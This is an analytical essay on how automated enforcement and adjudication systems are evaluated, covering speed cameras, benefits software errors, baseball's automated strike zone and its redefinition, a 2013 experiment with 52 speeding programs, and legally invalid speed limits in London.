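# Evaluating automated enforcement and adjudication: accuracy, appeals, transparency, human review and the rule in practice

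## What automated enforcement and adjudication are, and why accuracy became the test

In automated enforcement, a system detects a breach of a rule and triggers a penalty or other consequence, with little or no human decision in between. A speed camera, for example, measures a car's speed and photographs its number plate, which starts the process that ends in a fine. In automated adjudication, a system decides how a rule applies to a disputed case, or drafts the decision for a person to sign. The US state of Nevada has planned such a tool for unemployment benefit. It would use hearing transcripts and documents to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim, and a human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The aim, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

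Such systems may apply a rule or a standard. A rule specifies in advance which facts lead to which outcome, for example that anyone driving above 50 mph commits an offence. A standard requires judgement, for example about whether a driver's speed was reasonable in the circumstances. Both examples come from *Technological Due Process* (2008), in which the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that software can only apply rules, because programmers settle the outcome for each set of facts beforehand. That claim is now somewhat dated, because a language model will answer a question about reasonableness as readily as one about speed, though it is a separate question whether the answer amounts to judgement.

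Citron also separates fully automated systems from mixed ones. In the US school lunch programme, a computer matches pupils' names with those of families on benefits and registers the children for free meals without any official taking part. In a mixed system, a person has some role, either before the decision or on appeal.

Much of the debate about these systems concerns four settings, and mistakes have different consequences in each. In policing, cameras detect most speeding offences in the UK, and facial recognition software compares passing faces with a watchlist and alerts officers to apparent matches. A mistake may lead to a fine in the post or a stop in the street.

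Companies that hand out work through an app can close a worker's account after an automated check, which immediately ends the worker's income from that app. Many employees with a union contract can be fired only for "just cause", a standard that human arbitrators apply. AI can now draft the arbitrator's award. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) argues that US courts cannot enforce an award that AI has generated without human involvement, at least under the Federal Arbitration Act as Congress wrote it.

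Sport looks like the easy case because the rules seem exact and a large audience watches every call. In 2026 Major League Baseball began using the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), a set of tracking cameras, to rule on pitches that a team challenges (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Baseball*).

Criminal courts use scores that estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial, so an error can wrongly keep someone in jail. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide for agencies considering buying AI, rules out systems that decide detention or sentences with no possibility of substantial human review, unless the agency can fix that defect.

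### One speeding fine, stage by stage

Suppose a camera in England records a car at 36 mph where the limit is 30. The process from law to final outcome has eight stages, each of which can fail while the others work: written rule, specification, measurement, application, penalty, notice, review and remedy.

The written rule is very plain, but it can still produce a result that few people would want. Police, fire and ambulance vehicles may exceed the speed limit when keeping to it would hinder their work, but volunteers who carry blood by motorcycle may not, because a 2021 court ruling put them outside the exemption. If a camera records one of these volunteers speeding on the way to a hospital, the recorded violation is correct under the law.

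Specification turns the rule into numbers and code. Hatton's *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences* (2025) sets out the figures that the National Police Chiefs' Council recommends to British forces. In a 30 mph zone, action normally starts at 35 mph with a speed awareness course or a fixed penalty, and a court summons follows from 50 mph. Across all the limits in the guidance, the starting point is the limit plus 10 per cent plus 2 mph, a formula that no statute contains. Hatton concedes that publishing the figures has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers now know they are unlikely to face action below them. Rule translation is the set of choices that turn a written rule into measurements, thresholds and code, and these choices can go much more seriously wrong than this. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) recounts how an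 Arkansas algorithm for assessing disabled patients cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

An approved device may overstate a car's speed by no more than 2 mph, or by 3 per cent at speeds above 66 mph. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) also requires automatic cameras to take a second, independent reading, usually by a different physical method, and to reject the offence if the two differ by more than 10 per cent. At 36 mph that check catches only discrepancies above 3.6 mph, so the annual calibration has to catch smaller faults. Calibration cannot show who was driving, which matters because the law punishes the driver.

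Application joins the facts to the rule. An operator must verify each camera record before it leaves the system, and the Home Office expects the software to let an officer weigh extenuating circumstances. But a photograph contains little about why the driver was speeding. An officer at the roadside can ask the driver, and can consider the weather or children nearby. Hatton writes that cameras by their nature take no account of mitigating factors, and that drivers may see this as unfair. His point is just about compatible with the Home Office's expectation, because an officer reviewing the record can show leniency but usually lacks the information to judge whether it is warranted.

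The penalty for 36 mph is normally £100 and three points on the licence, or the course if the driver has not taken one in the past three years. A driver at 49 mph who receives a fixed penalty pays the same £100. The police send notice by letter within 14 days, and the recipient has 28 days to name the driver, according to the British government's page *Speeding penalties*. Notice fails when the letter never arrives. Citron found failures of notice in the US system that matches databases to trace parents who owe child support, where courts had entered default judgments against innocent people who never heard of the claim.

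For an English driver, review means pleading not guilty in court, where the fine can rise to £1,000, or £2,500 for a motorway offence. A driver who is sure the camera was wrong must therefore choose between paying £100 and risking a much larger fine, and some will presumably pay. The last stage, remedy, means correcting the individual's case and fixing the fault for everyone else. The child-support system confused one man with a debtor who owed $206,000, and he needed a lawyer and more than two months to clear his name.

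When a manufacturer or a police force calls a camera accurate, the claim normally covers measurement alone.

### Two kinds of error

A system can make two kinds of error. A wrongful finding, or false positive, penalises someone who broke no rule, while a missed breach, or false negative, lets off someone who did. The threshold is the value at which a measurement triggers a consequence, and moving it usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the limit is 30 mph, action starts at 35 and the device overstates by at most 2 mph, a driver who gets a penalty was doing at least 33, but drivers recorded at 31 to 34 mph normally go free. NZ Police said in reply to a request for information that they make no allowance for measurement uncertainty, and that the infringement notice carries the speed the device recorded. Where no other margin applies, a driver just under the limit could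 get a ticket because of measurement error, which is the difference between what the sensor reports and the actual value.

How much an error rate matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of checked cases that are real breaches or real matches with the person sought. In an invented example, an airport system checks a million travellers, of whom 100 are on a list of wanted people. It catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other travellers. The system is right about 99.9 per cent of travellers, but it has flagged about 1,000 people who are not on the list along with the 99 who are. Roughly ten in every eleven people the guards pull aside are therefore not on the list. A system that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99 per cent of travellers.

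The "No Fly" programme in the United States, which compares passengers' names with a database of suspected terrorists, produced tens of thousands of matches for federal screeners between 2003 and January 2006, more than half of which were misidentifications. Citron blames faulty records and crude matching of similar names. These faults matter more because so few passengers are actually on the list.

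### The argument from accuracy

The case for automation rests on what Wang and colleagues describe as a widely held belief that technology can be more accurate than people. Its appeal is strongest for rules with a number in them, such as speed limits. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The written rule fixes the right outcome in each case.
2. Someone can measure how often a system agrees with that outcome.
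3. The system agrees with it more often than the people it replaces.
4. Agreeing more often means less wrongful harm.
5. Nothing of comparable weight is lost.

So the authority should adopt the system.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion is hard to reject. Most published evidence concerns the third, and the others are usually left unstated. The second is more demanding than it seems, because it requires a ground truth, an answer that everyone accepts as correct when scoring the system. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to the US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, sees real efficiency gains from AI but notes that agencies lack clear performance standards and even working definitions of "fair" and "safe".

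The fourth premise can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose officials make 100 mistakes a month, of which 10 are wrongful findings and 90 are missed breaches. A machine replaces them and makes 50 mistakes, of which 40 are wrongful findings. The total number of mistakes has halved, but four times as many innocent people are penalised.

### How good are the people?

The argument deserves to be taken seriously. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the well-documented error and bias of human officials, and recommend that agencies ask whether an AI tool would be likely to outperform the status quo. Bell (2021) points out that junior officials use their discretion inconsistently and drift away from policy, which AI could in theory correct. People have long defended rules in a similar way, arguing that rules stop decision-makers from favouring people they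 like.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of US benefits offices, provides the fullest recent evidence. During the pandemic, claims for unemployment benefit reached up to 33 times the normal volume in some states. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by 42 per cent. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money. In 2023, well after the emergency, officials handled nearly half of all refusals of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice.

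That last figure combines wrong decisions with right decisions that the office explained badly, so it is not the human error rate that premise 3 requires. A poor human record also does not show that a machine would do better. Michigan's automated fraud detection system accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants, and 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. Ho and colleagues cite both failures and conclude that agencies need benchmarks to establish whether a person or a machine carries the greater "risk of an erroneous deprivation".

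The phrase comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court told judges how to decide what procedure the Constitution requires. Judges must weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Accuracy was therefore part of American law on fair procedure long before anyone proposed automating a hearing.

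US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could make government both more capable and easier to inspect, because courts and the public could use it to search large records and test an agency's assumptions. Caputo would give audited performance a larger role by having judges defer to agencies that had audited their systems for quality, fairness and accuracy. This proposal is more demanding than the argument from accuracy alone, because it makes disclosure a condition of deference.

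### Technological due process

Citron set out the opposing concern in 2008, and later writers still work from it. Administrative law had separated making general rules, which agencies did in public after inviting comment, from deciding individual cases, which they did with notice and a hearing. Citron argued that automated systems do both at once without either set of safeguards, and that a programmer who misreads a policy in effect writes a new one without giving anyone a chance to comment.

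The main example is Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. That rule took two years to correct. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, even though caseworkers reviewed and finalised its results.

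Defenders of the argument from accuracy are right that proper testing would have exposed the false rules in Colorado's system, which the state had piloted for twenty days in a few counties. But testing for accuracy means comparing the code with the law, and the people in Colorado who had a reason to do that could see only the result. Citron suspected that smaller distortions elsewhere were more likely to survive because nobody would notice them. Under the *Mathews* test, a court weighs the high cost of deciphering a system's logic against the comparatively small value of one claimant's benefits, so it will probably refuse the expert evidence, even though the same fault may affect thousands of others.

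Citron recommended that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each small decision. Hearing officers should learn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and should explain in writing why they relied on a computer's finding. Agencies should leave the application of standards to people. Citron preferred automation to human discretion where consistency matters more than fitting the decision to the case, or where human prejudice is the greater danger.

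Other critics would reject that bargain for contested cases. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, asks whether English law should enforce a fully autonomous AI's decision in a construction dispute, and argues that the system's present technical weakness is irrelevant. On this view, adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgement, so the objection is to premise 5 and would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

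## How a written rule changes when it is built into a system

An automated system can be accurate only if each case has a right answer, and Premise 1 assumes that the written rule supplies that answer before anyone starts building. Few people would expect this of a standard such as just cause, so a fair test needs a rule defined by physical landmarks and distances, such as baseball's strike zone. Major League Baseball (MLB) spent seven years working out how a machine should apply that rule.

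### The strike zone on paper

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher, over home plate, a five-sided slab in the ground. If the batter does not swing, an umpire behind the catcher decides whether the ball went through the strike zone, an invisible region above the plate. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and any other is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, while four balls earn a walk, a free advance to first base. A bigger zone therefore helps pitchers at the expense of batters.

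The strike zone extends from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between the shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, measured as the batter stands ready to swing. According to MLB's *Strike Zone*, a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball crosses any part of home plate between those heights. The plate is 17 inches wide and 17 inches deep, so the zone is three-dimensional. This version of the rule dates from 1996.

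Umpires began calling balls and strikes in 1864 to stop teams wasting time. Games then ended at sunset or at a curfew, so a team in the lead could stall by throwing pitches that nobody could hit or, when batting, by missing on purpose. The strike zone marked out the pitches that a batter could reasonably hit, though a pitch inside it can still be practically unhittable. Under the rulebook, the umpire's call is final and players may not argue about balls and strikes, so a pitch outside the zone counts as a strike if the umpire calls it one.

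The strike zone is less clearly defined than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their argument depends on its being clear, because if even a clear rule needs translating, vaguer ones will too. Boyle (2018), in *The universal strike zone*, pointed to online diagrams that put the "midpoint" somewhere other than the middle, and argued that the definition was too subjective for a machine to apply until someone refined it. Defector's *What Is a Strike* raises the problem that the midpoint also moves if the batter hitches up his trousers. But vagueness accounts for only part of what MLB changed. MLB also stopped using the depth of home plate, even though that measurement is undisputed.

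The study ran from December 2024 to December 2025. Wang and her co-authors interviewed seven MLB executives and eleven fans. They watched four pre-season games, one minor-league game and the All-Star Game, and one researcher attended two training camps for umpires. They also read five books on the history of the rules, about 40 press articles and documents in the Baseball Hall of Fame's research centre. They did not interview players or working umpires, so the study's explanations of the design choices come largely from the league that made them.

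### Seven years of settings

MLB first tried the system in July 2019 in the Atlantic League, an independent league that served as its test site. Close Call Sports (2019) reported a change to that league's strike zone alongside the first automated call, and many more changes followed. The table gives the settings Wang and colleagues compiled, with the earliest year press reports give for each.

| Feature | Rulebook | Settings MLB tried | Setting MLB adopted |
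|---|---|---|---|
| Top of zone | Midpoint between shoulders and top of trousers, in stance | By height (2019), 56% of height (2021), 51% (2022), by stance (2023) | 53.5% of standing height (2024) |
| Bottom of zone | Just below the kneecap, in stance | By height (2019), 28% of height (2021), 27% (2022), by stance (2023) | 27% of standing height (2024) |
| Width | Width of the plate, 17 inches | 17 inches (2019), 19 inches (2020) | 17 inches (2023) |
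| Shape | Solid above the whole plate | Solid (2019), flat planes at the front of the plate and 10 inches from its back tip (2021) | One flat plane halfway across the plate (2023) |
| Who makes the call | Umpire | System on every pitch (2019), system or challenges (2022) | Umpire, with challenges to the system (2024) |

MLB moved from stance to height because of the limits of its cameras. Stance differs between batters and can change from one pitch to the next. In 2023, after switching to Hawk-Eye, a tracking system with twelve cameras around the field, MLB tried to follow the batter's posture. It set the bottom of the zone at the bend of the back knee and the top 8 inches above the midpoint of the hips. Neither point exactly matches the rulebook's. According to an MLB document, the system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, where the rulebook puts the top of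 the zone. MLB went back to height because it did not trust the stance data enough to run games on them.

Independent testers measure every player's height before the season, and MLB must certify the figure before the player may appear in a game, according to MLB (2025). For a batter exactly six feet tall, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. Recording that batter as an inch too tall would raise the top of the zone by about half an inch and the bottom by about a quarter of an inch. Two players of equal height get the same zone even if one has much longer legs. Under the written rule, a batter could make the zone smaller by crouching, but crouching has no effect on the zone under ABS.

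MLB based its choice of 53.5 per cent, rather than 53 or 54, on test results and players' reactions, not on the cameras or the meaning of the word "midpoint". The league wanted more balls in play because fans had said they wanted more action, so it watched how strikeouts and walks changed under each setting. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks by enough to offset the gain. The final numbers produced slightly fewer strikeouts in testing and a zone slightly smaller than the one umpires were calling. Michigan Public (2025) reported that MLB also lowered the automated zone after players found it taller than they expected.

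A sports league is free to adjust its rules for entertainment, and MLB did so openly in 2023 when it introduced a clock to speed up pitchers. Wang and colleagues see a parallel in speed cameras, where a local authority's income depends on how many violations it decides to count. An authority that set its enforcement threshold based on revenue would change the rule for drivers, as MLB did for players, but its motive would be much harder to defend because it doesn't have a league's freedom to set rules for commercial reasons.

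MLB also had to decide how many pitches the system should call. Under full automation, ABS judged every pitch and sent the result to the umpire's earpiece. That would have ended "framing", in which a catcher subtly moves his body so that a borderline pitch looks like a strike. Baseball people regard framing as an art, though an outsider might call it cheating, and some catchers owe part of their careers to it. Under the challenge system, the umpire still makes the initial call and can still be fooled. Players must also choose carefully which calls to challenge, because a team loses the right to challenge after two failures. Most players and fans preferred a human umpire, with or without challenges, to full automation, so the league's choice of the challenge system was also the more popular one.

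If ABS applies its zone better than an umpire does, MLB gives up some accuracy whenever it leaves a pitch to the umpire. The league accepted that loss to preserve something it valued more, which is a reason to doubt premise 5.

### A curveball at the knees

The change of shape is the hardest to reconcile with premise 1, because MLB started with the written rule, could enforce it, and then dropped it.

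In an invented example, a pitcher throws a curveball to the six-foot batter, and the bottom of the zone is assumed to be 19.4 inches under both the rulebook and ABS. The ball drops 1.5 inches for every 8.5 inches it travels towards the catcher. When it reaches the front edge of home plate, the top of the ball is 20 inches above the ground, so a sliver of it is inside the zone, which is enough for a strike under the rulebook. Halfway across the plate, 8.5 inches further on, the top of the ball is at 18.5 inches, so the whole ball is almost an inch below the zone. ABS now measures only at that halfway plane, so it calls the pitch a ball.

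A pitch that is in the strike zone at the front of the plate but outside it at the middle is a strike if the system uses a solid zone or a flat plane at the front, and a ball if it uses a flat plane at the middle. The calls differ because the zone is defined differently, not because the cameras made an error. A high, looping curve can pass over the zone at the front and middle of the plate and drop into it at the back, so it is a strike only under the solid zone.

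In 2019 the automated ball-strike system (ABS) enforced a three-dimensional strike zone, which players described as "unique" and "uncomfortable". They complained especially about curveballs that clipped the zone, which umpires normally called balls. MLB's vice president for umpire operations said the league kept asking umpires which pitches they would never call a strike. Some answered that calling such a pitch a strike would make the players on the bench go "crazy" and the system would lose its integrity. MLB moved the plane used to judge pitches back from the front of the plate until the disputed curveballs fell outside the zone. Baseball America's *Following the Rules* reports that each attempt to reproduce the rulebook zone frustrated players, umpires and fans.

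A defender of premise 1 can reply that the curveballs really were strikes: umpires had been making the same mistake for decades, players had got used to it, and MLB backed down when a machine corrected it. This reply is coherent, and the complaints alone cannot refute it, since people often dislike it when a rule is first enforced accurately. But the defender must then say that the 2019 version was right about every such curveball and the current version is wrong, even though the league that writes the rules prefers the current one. Anyone who thinks MLB improved the system by moving the plane has accepted that the written definition did not determine the right call.

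### What the rulebook contains in 2026

MLB seems not to have amended the definition, which would have avoided the conflict. The Joint Competition Committee, made up of six team owners, four players and one umpire, approved the challenge system in September 2025. The announcement describes the zone for challenges as a flat rectangle in the middle of home plate, with the percentages of height given above. But an April 2026 Defector article quotes an official rulebook for that season that still refers to the kneecap, the shoulders and the trousers, and requires the umpire to judge them "from the batter's stance".

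MLB probably added a second definition of the strike zone for challenges and kept the original for everything else. Other writers describe the change as though the new definition had replaced the old one. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from Umpire Scorecards, a website that grades umpires, captions a picture of the ABS rectangle "new rule-book strike zone", but the text that Defector quotes contradicts this.

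An umpire who calls the invented curveball a strike has applied the rulebook correctly. If the batter taps his helmet to challenge, the call becomes a ball. Otherwise it remains a strike. Both outcomes follow from rules that MLB has adopted, so the right call depends on whether a player challenges. Baseball Savant (2026), the league's public data site, also uses two zones. It plots pitches from 2026 against the new zone and pitches from earlier seasons against one that depends on the batter's stance and sits at the front of the plate.

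### Law in books and law in action

In 1910, the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound distinguished "law in books", the rules that statutes and judgments lay down, from "law in action", what officials actually do. Wang and colleagues borrow the distinction but misattribute it to the poet Ezra Pound. They argue that MLB preferred the law in action, since it fitted the strike zone to the umpires' habits.

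Before the 2026 season, the players' union (MLBPA) asked MLB for data on how umpires called pitches and published the results as *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*. The strike zone that umpires called was closer to an oval than a rectangle. They called strikes on 50 to 70 per cent of pitches just inside the rectangle's corners and on 9 to 20 per cent of pitches just outside them. The oval grew when the pitcher was behind in the count and shrank when the pitcher was ahead, so umpires were in effect helping whoever was behind.

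The league graded umpires against yet another zone, which ended one and a half ball widths above the belt buckle, with an extra inch of tolerance above and below. An umpire who wanted good marks had reason to follow this zone instead of the one in the rulebook.

The ABS strike zone matches no earlier rulebook definition and no zone that umpires had been calling. On average, its top is about three-quarters of an inch below, and its bottom about an inch above, the edges where umpires called strikes half the time. It has square corners and stays the same size regardless of the score. MLB based its treatment of curveballs on umpires' practice, took its width from the rulebook, and used its own experiments to choose the percentages of a batter's height that set the top and bottom.

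Baseball's automated ball-strike challenge system affects many more pitches than the ones it decides. In FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How*, Ben Clemens compared calls up to 25 April in the 2025 and 2026 seasons. He kept only batters who played in both, adjusted each pitch for the batter's height, and mapped the area where a pitch was more likely than not to be called a strike. For a six-foot batter, that area shrank from about 454 to 439 square inches, a fall of between 2 and 5 per cent. The share of fastballs up to four inches above the new upper limit that were called strikes fell from 54.3 to 40.8 per cent.

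Clemens then restored the umpires' original call on every challenged pitch. The result barely changed, so the umpires themselves were calling a smaller zone. The data cover only one month of one season, and Clemens notes that the league has moved the zone before, without changing the rulebook, by changing how it evaluates umpires. That may also explain some of this shift. Umpires also kept some old habits, as the zone did not shrink when the batter already had three balls.

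A batter can now challenge calls that follow those habits. On 6 April 2026 Kyle Schwarber of Philadelphia had three balls and no strikes when the umpire called a strike on a pitch above the zone. Players traditionally accepted such calls. Schwarber challenged it, got his walk and later scored the winning run.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

The strike zone might be a special case because it depends on the batter's body. Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested how much freedom a programmer has with a speed limit, which is just a number. They reported the test in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper for a 2013 conference on robots and law at Stanford.

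Four academics fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during an hour-long commute. They gave the recording and the speed limits to 52 programmers, who worked separately. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), these were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each had to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

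Most of that range comes from how a program decides when one offence ends and the next begins, which traffic law had never had to define. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and the driver spends ten minutes of the hour above the limit, in four separate stretches. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets, one that treats each stretch as an offence issues four, and one that ignores small excesses might issue none. At England's usual £100 per ticket, the driver would owe £60,000, £400 or nothing for the same journey and the same speed readings.

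An officer with a speed gun normally gets one reading as a car passes, so a speed limit could be written without saying how to count offences over a whole drive. A system that records speed continuously needs rules for this, including whether a new offence starts after the driver dips below the limit for two seconds, and whether a long stretch of speeding should bring a larger fine than a short one. In one test, a car with its cruise control set exactly to the limit also went over it on hills, so a program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to comply.

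Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) notes that programs could also vary because a programmer could follow the letter of the law and penalise every violation, or follow its intent and tolerate minor ones. Shay and her colleagues also gave one subgroup a software specification that had been through legal review, and that subgroup's programs varied less but still differed from one another.

The experiment was limited to one car, one commute and students without legal training, and nobody had to pay the fines. Some of the extreme results may be due to bad programming. A real agency would have its lawyers choose one approach, and every driver would then face the same program. That would make enforcement consistent, but the agency would still be supplying details that the speed limit left open. For that reason, the researchers warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors and wanted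 people with authority to make rules to decide such details.

The programmers had little faith in the results. When asked whether they would want to drive on roads that their own programs policed, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could write a secret exemption for herself.

Practical Ethics distinguishes a program that gets a fact wrong from one that leaves out discretion people would want to keep. The 600 tickets are an example of the second, since each records a real violation. The author also wonders whether legislators accept strict liability for speeding, where the driver's reasons do not matter, partly because they expect most violations to go unpunished. If so, a fine that seemed reasonable when police caught one violation in several hundred becomes a different penalty when a sensor catches them all, even though the statute has not changed.

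Better tools might help with part of this. Grimmelmann's *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. Its designers wanted the program to follow the law clause by clause, whereas most tax software treats the law as a loose design document. This makes it easier for a lawyer to check each clause against its code. The false income limits in Colorado's benefits system would have stood out, because no clause would have matched them. Researchers can also prove mathematically that an M++ program carries out its instructions correctly. But such a proof takes the instructions as given, so it cannot show that they express what the law means. A programmer also has no clause to follow where the legislature never wrote one, for example on how many offences a ten-minute stretch of speeding contains.

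Software that applies a law can get the law wrong even when legal experts help build it. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik, Banovic and Green observed fifteen teams as they turned a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied harsher tests than the law required, even when a legal expert had taken part. The participants did not notice the errors.

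Language models can now write a speeding program in seconds, but this does not settle the legal question of what counts as one offence. If the person giving the instructions does not define it, the program will still apply some definition, and that person may never learn that there was a choice. In 2013 the choice was at least visible because 52 programmers disagreed.

Many such choices are already in everyday use. At the conference, the moderator, Harry Surden, gave the example of TurboTax, American software for preparing tax returns. It contains many judgements about what tax law means, and the tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

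### Is the technology the rule?

Wang and colleagues conclude from baseball that "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is", so evaluators should stop treating the technology as an approximation of a rule that exists elsewhere. They illustrate this with an old joke about three umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Wang and colleagues compare the automated ball-strike system (ABS) to the third umpire.

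Umpire Scorecards reached a similar view for practical reasons. It used to grade umpires against a flat zone at the front of the plate and counted only near-certain errors, because it accepted that this zone was not necessarily the right one. In 2026 it switched to the ABS zone and dropped the near-certainty requirement. The site argues that if ABS can overturn an umpire's call, the ABS zone is "the operative definition of a strike". By its own estimate, the change would make the same umpires appear up to two percentage points less accurate.

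The study's example outside sport is content moderation. A social media company may publish a long policy on hate speech, but users learn what its filter removes and word their posts to get past it, so the filter is the rule that matters to them. What the system enforces is plainly the right basis for predicting what will happen to a post, a pitch or a driver.

However, this argument seems to imply that the system can never make a mistake, because if the technology is the rule, it can never break the rule. Yet people easily identify mistakes in ABS. Its tracking has a margin of error of about a sixth of an inch, so it will sometimes put a ball on the wrong side of the line. Baseball Reference's *Strike zone* gives a clearer case. A pitch that bounces before it reaches the plate is always a ball, but the tracking system could not distinguish a bounced pitch that came up through the zone from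 a proper strike. Anyone who calls that an error is judging the system's output by a separate standard.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart dealt with the same puzzle in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a game with an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule, which the players also use to judge how they are doing. If the scorer could award points at will, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". A ruling can therefore be final and still be wrong. The umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them confuses finality with correctness, and the study risks making the same mistake about a machine.

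Wang and her co-authors have a good reply if they claim less. They can say that building the system made a new rule, but that the rule is the system's specification and not each individual result. For challenged pitches, MLB has replaced the kneecap and the shoulders with a rectangle at fixed percentages of height. That rectangle is now a real rule, so measuring its "accuracy" against the old definition would miss the point. The system can still malfunction, because a tracking error, a bounce or a wrongly recorded height can produce a call that doesn't match the rectangle.

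Checking a system only against its specification misses errors in the specification itself, and the worst failures are of that kind. Colorado's benefits software did exactly what its specification required, including applying false income limits. We can tell that the state wrongly denied Medicaid to cancer patients only by checking the law. Until the state corrected the software, the rule that affected patients' treatment in practice was the illegal one in the software.

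Colorado's departure from the written rule was an error and baseball's was an amendment, because only baseball's was made by people with the authority to change the rule. MLB's committee had the power to adopt a new strike zone, and it did so after years of trials and published the numbers. Colorado's programmers had no power to set income limits and probably did not realise they were doing so. No test of the software could show this difference, so an evaluator has to list the places where the specification adds to the written rule or departs from it, and find out who approved each one.

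Machine-learning systems make that harder. No one can inspect a hate-speech filter that learned from examples and find the equivalent of 53.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that when such a model enforces a policy, the rule that people experience becomes probabilistic and unstable. The better reply is then much weaker, because there is no exact specification for showing that an individual result is a malfunction. People can only judge the result against the written policy, and they may well disagree about the difficult posts.

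The study proposes asking people how they experience the system once it is in use. That would have helped in baseball, where players' discomfort exposed the problem with curveballs. Asking people is less likely to expose an unauthorised change. Fans praised ABS for getting calls right while it enforced a zone that differed from the rulebook's, and patients in Colorado saw only the refusal.

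## What accuracy is measured against

Premise 2 of the argument from accuracy assumes that the answers testers use to score a system are correct. Engineers test a speed camera by comparing its readings with those of a more accurate instrument, so their accuracy figure covers only the measurement of speed.

A speeding fine is right only if the camera measured the speed correctly, the police compared it with the limit that applied at that place and time, and that limit was legally valid. A laboratory can test the first condition, but the other two can fail even when the camera works perfectly.

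At Wimbledon in July 2025, the electronic line-calling system applied the wrong rule to a shot that its cameras may well have located to the millimetre. During a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, it announced "fault", a call that exists only for serves, although the shot had landed well inside the baseline. The All England Club, which runs the tournament, explained that the system had not registered the start of the point because a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court when the serve began. Similarly, cameras on some English motorways compared drivers' speeds with a variable limit that the signs no longer showed, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025).

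### A speed limit that a court found invalid

In autumn 2023 Transport for London (TfL), which manages the capital's main roads, cut the speed limit on part of the A20 near Sidcup to 40 mph, from 70 mph on some stretches and 50 mph on others. Water was collecting on the road, and a letter from London's mayor cited a series of incidents there between 2019 and 2022, including an overturned vehicle (Khan, 2025, *London Assembly (Plenary) Meeting 13 February 2025*). KentOnline reported that the Metropolitan Police sent drivers more than 60,000 notices of intended prosecution while the limit was in force.

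One driver, John Dunlop, fought his case in a magistrates' court. According to Highways News' *60,000 speeding convictions could be overturned if driver wins TfL case*, he argued that the temporary signs were smaller than the law requires and too low for drivers to see. He also argued that the public could not read the traffic order, the legal document specifying where the lower limit applied. A TfL manager agreed in evidence that such an order may make otherwise lawful driving a crime, but said that no statute required TfL to publish temporary orders. TfL had advertised the change in two local newspapers.

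The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, voted 16 to 3 for an independent investigation. Its motion, *A20 Independent Investigation* (2025), also recorded a concern that the wrong officer might have signed the order.

In November 2026 a court found the 40 mph limit on the A20 invalid, which put 66,000 fines in doubt, according to BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*. The penalty was the usual £100 and three points, and some drivers faced losing their licence or job.

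None of the objections to the limit concerned the cameras, and calibrating them would not have revealed a badly made order or an undersized sign. If the limit was void, a driver recorded at 55 mph on a stretch where the limit is normally 70 broke no speed limit. A driver recorded at 80 broke the ordinary limit, but the police had accused that driver of breaking a different one. If the ruling extends to everyone, the cameras could have been 100 per cent accurate in a year when hardly any of the fines they triggered were lawful.

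A court can strike down a rule because of the authority's motive for making it, which no test of the cameras enforcing the rule could detect. Croydon, a borough in south London, used cameras to fine people £160 for driving through six "low traffic neighbourhoods", residential areas it had closed to through traffic. A resident argued in the High Court that the council had introduced the restrictions to raise money. The judge accepted that they had raised a great deal, but said this did not in itself make them unlawful. Local Government Lawyer reported that he asked "whether the authorised purpose remained the cabinet's dominant purpose". He ruled the schemes unlawful and ordered the council to remove them. *Perry sitting on £6.5m of drivers' cash from unlawful LTN fines* (Downes, 2026) found that the council had refunded 8.5 per cent of the money by December 2026.

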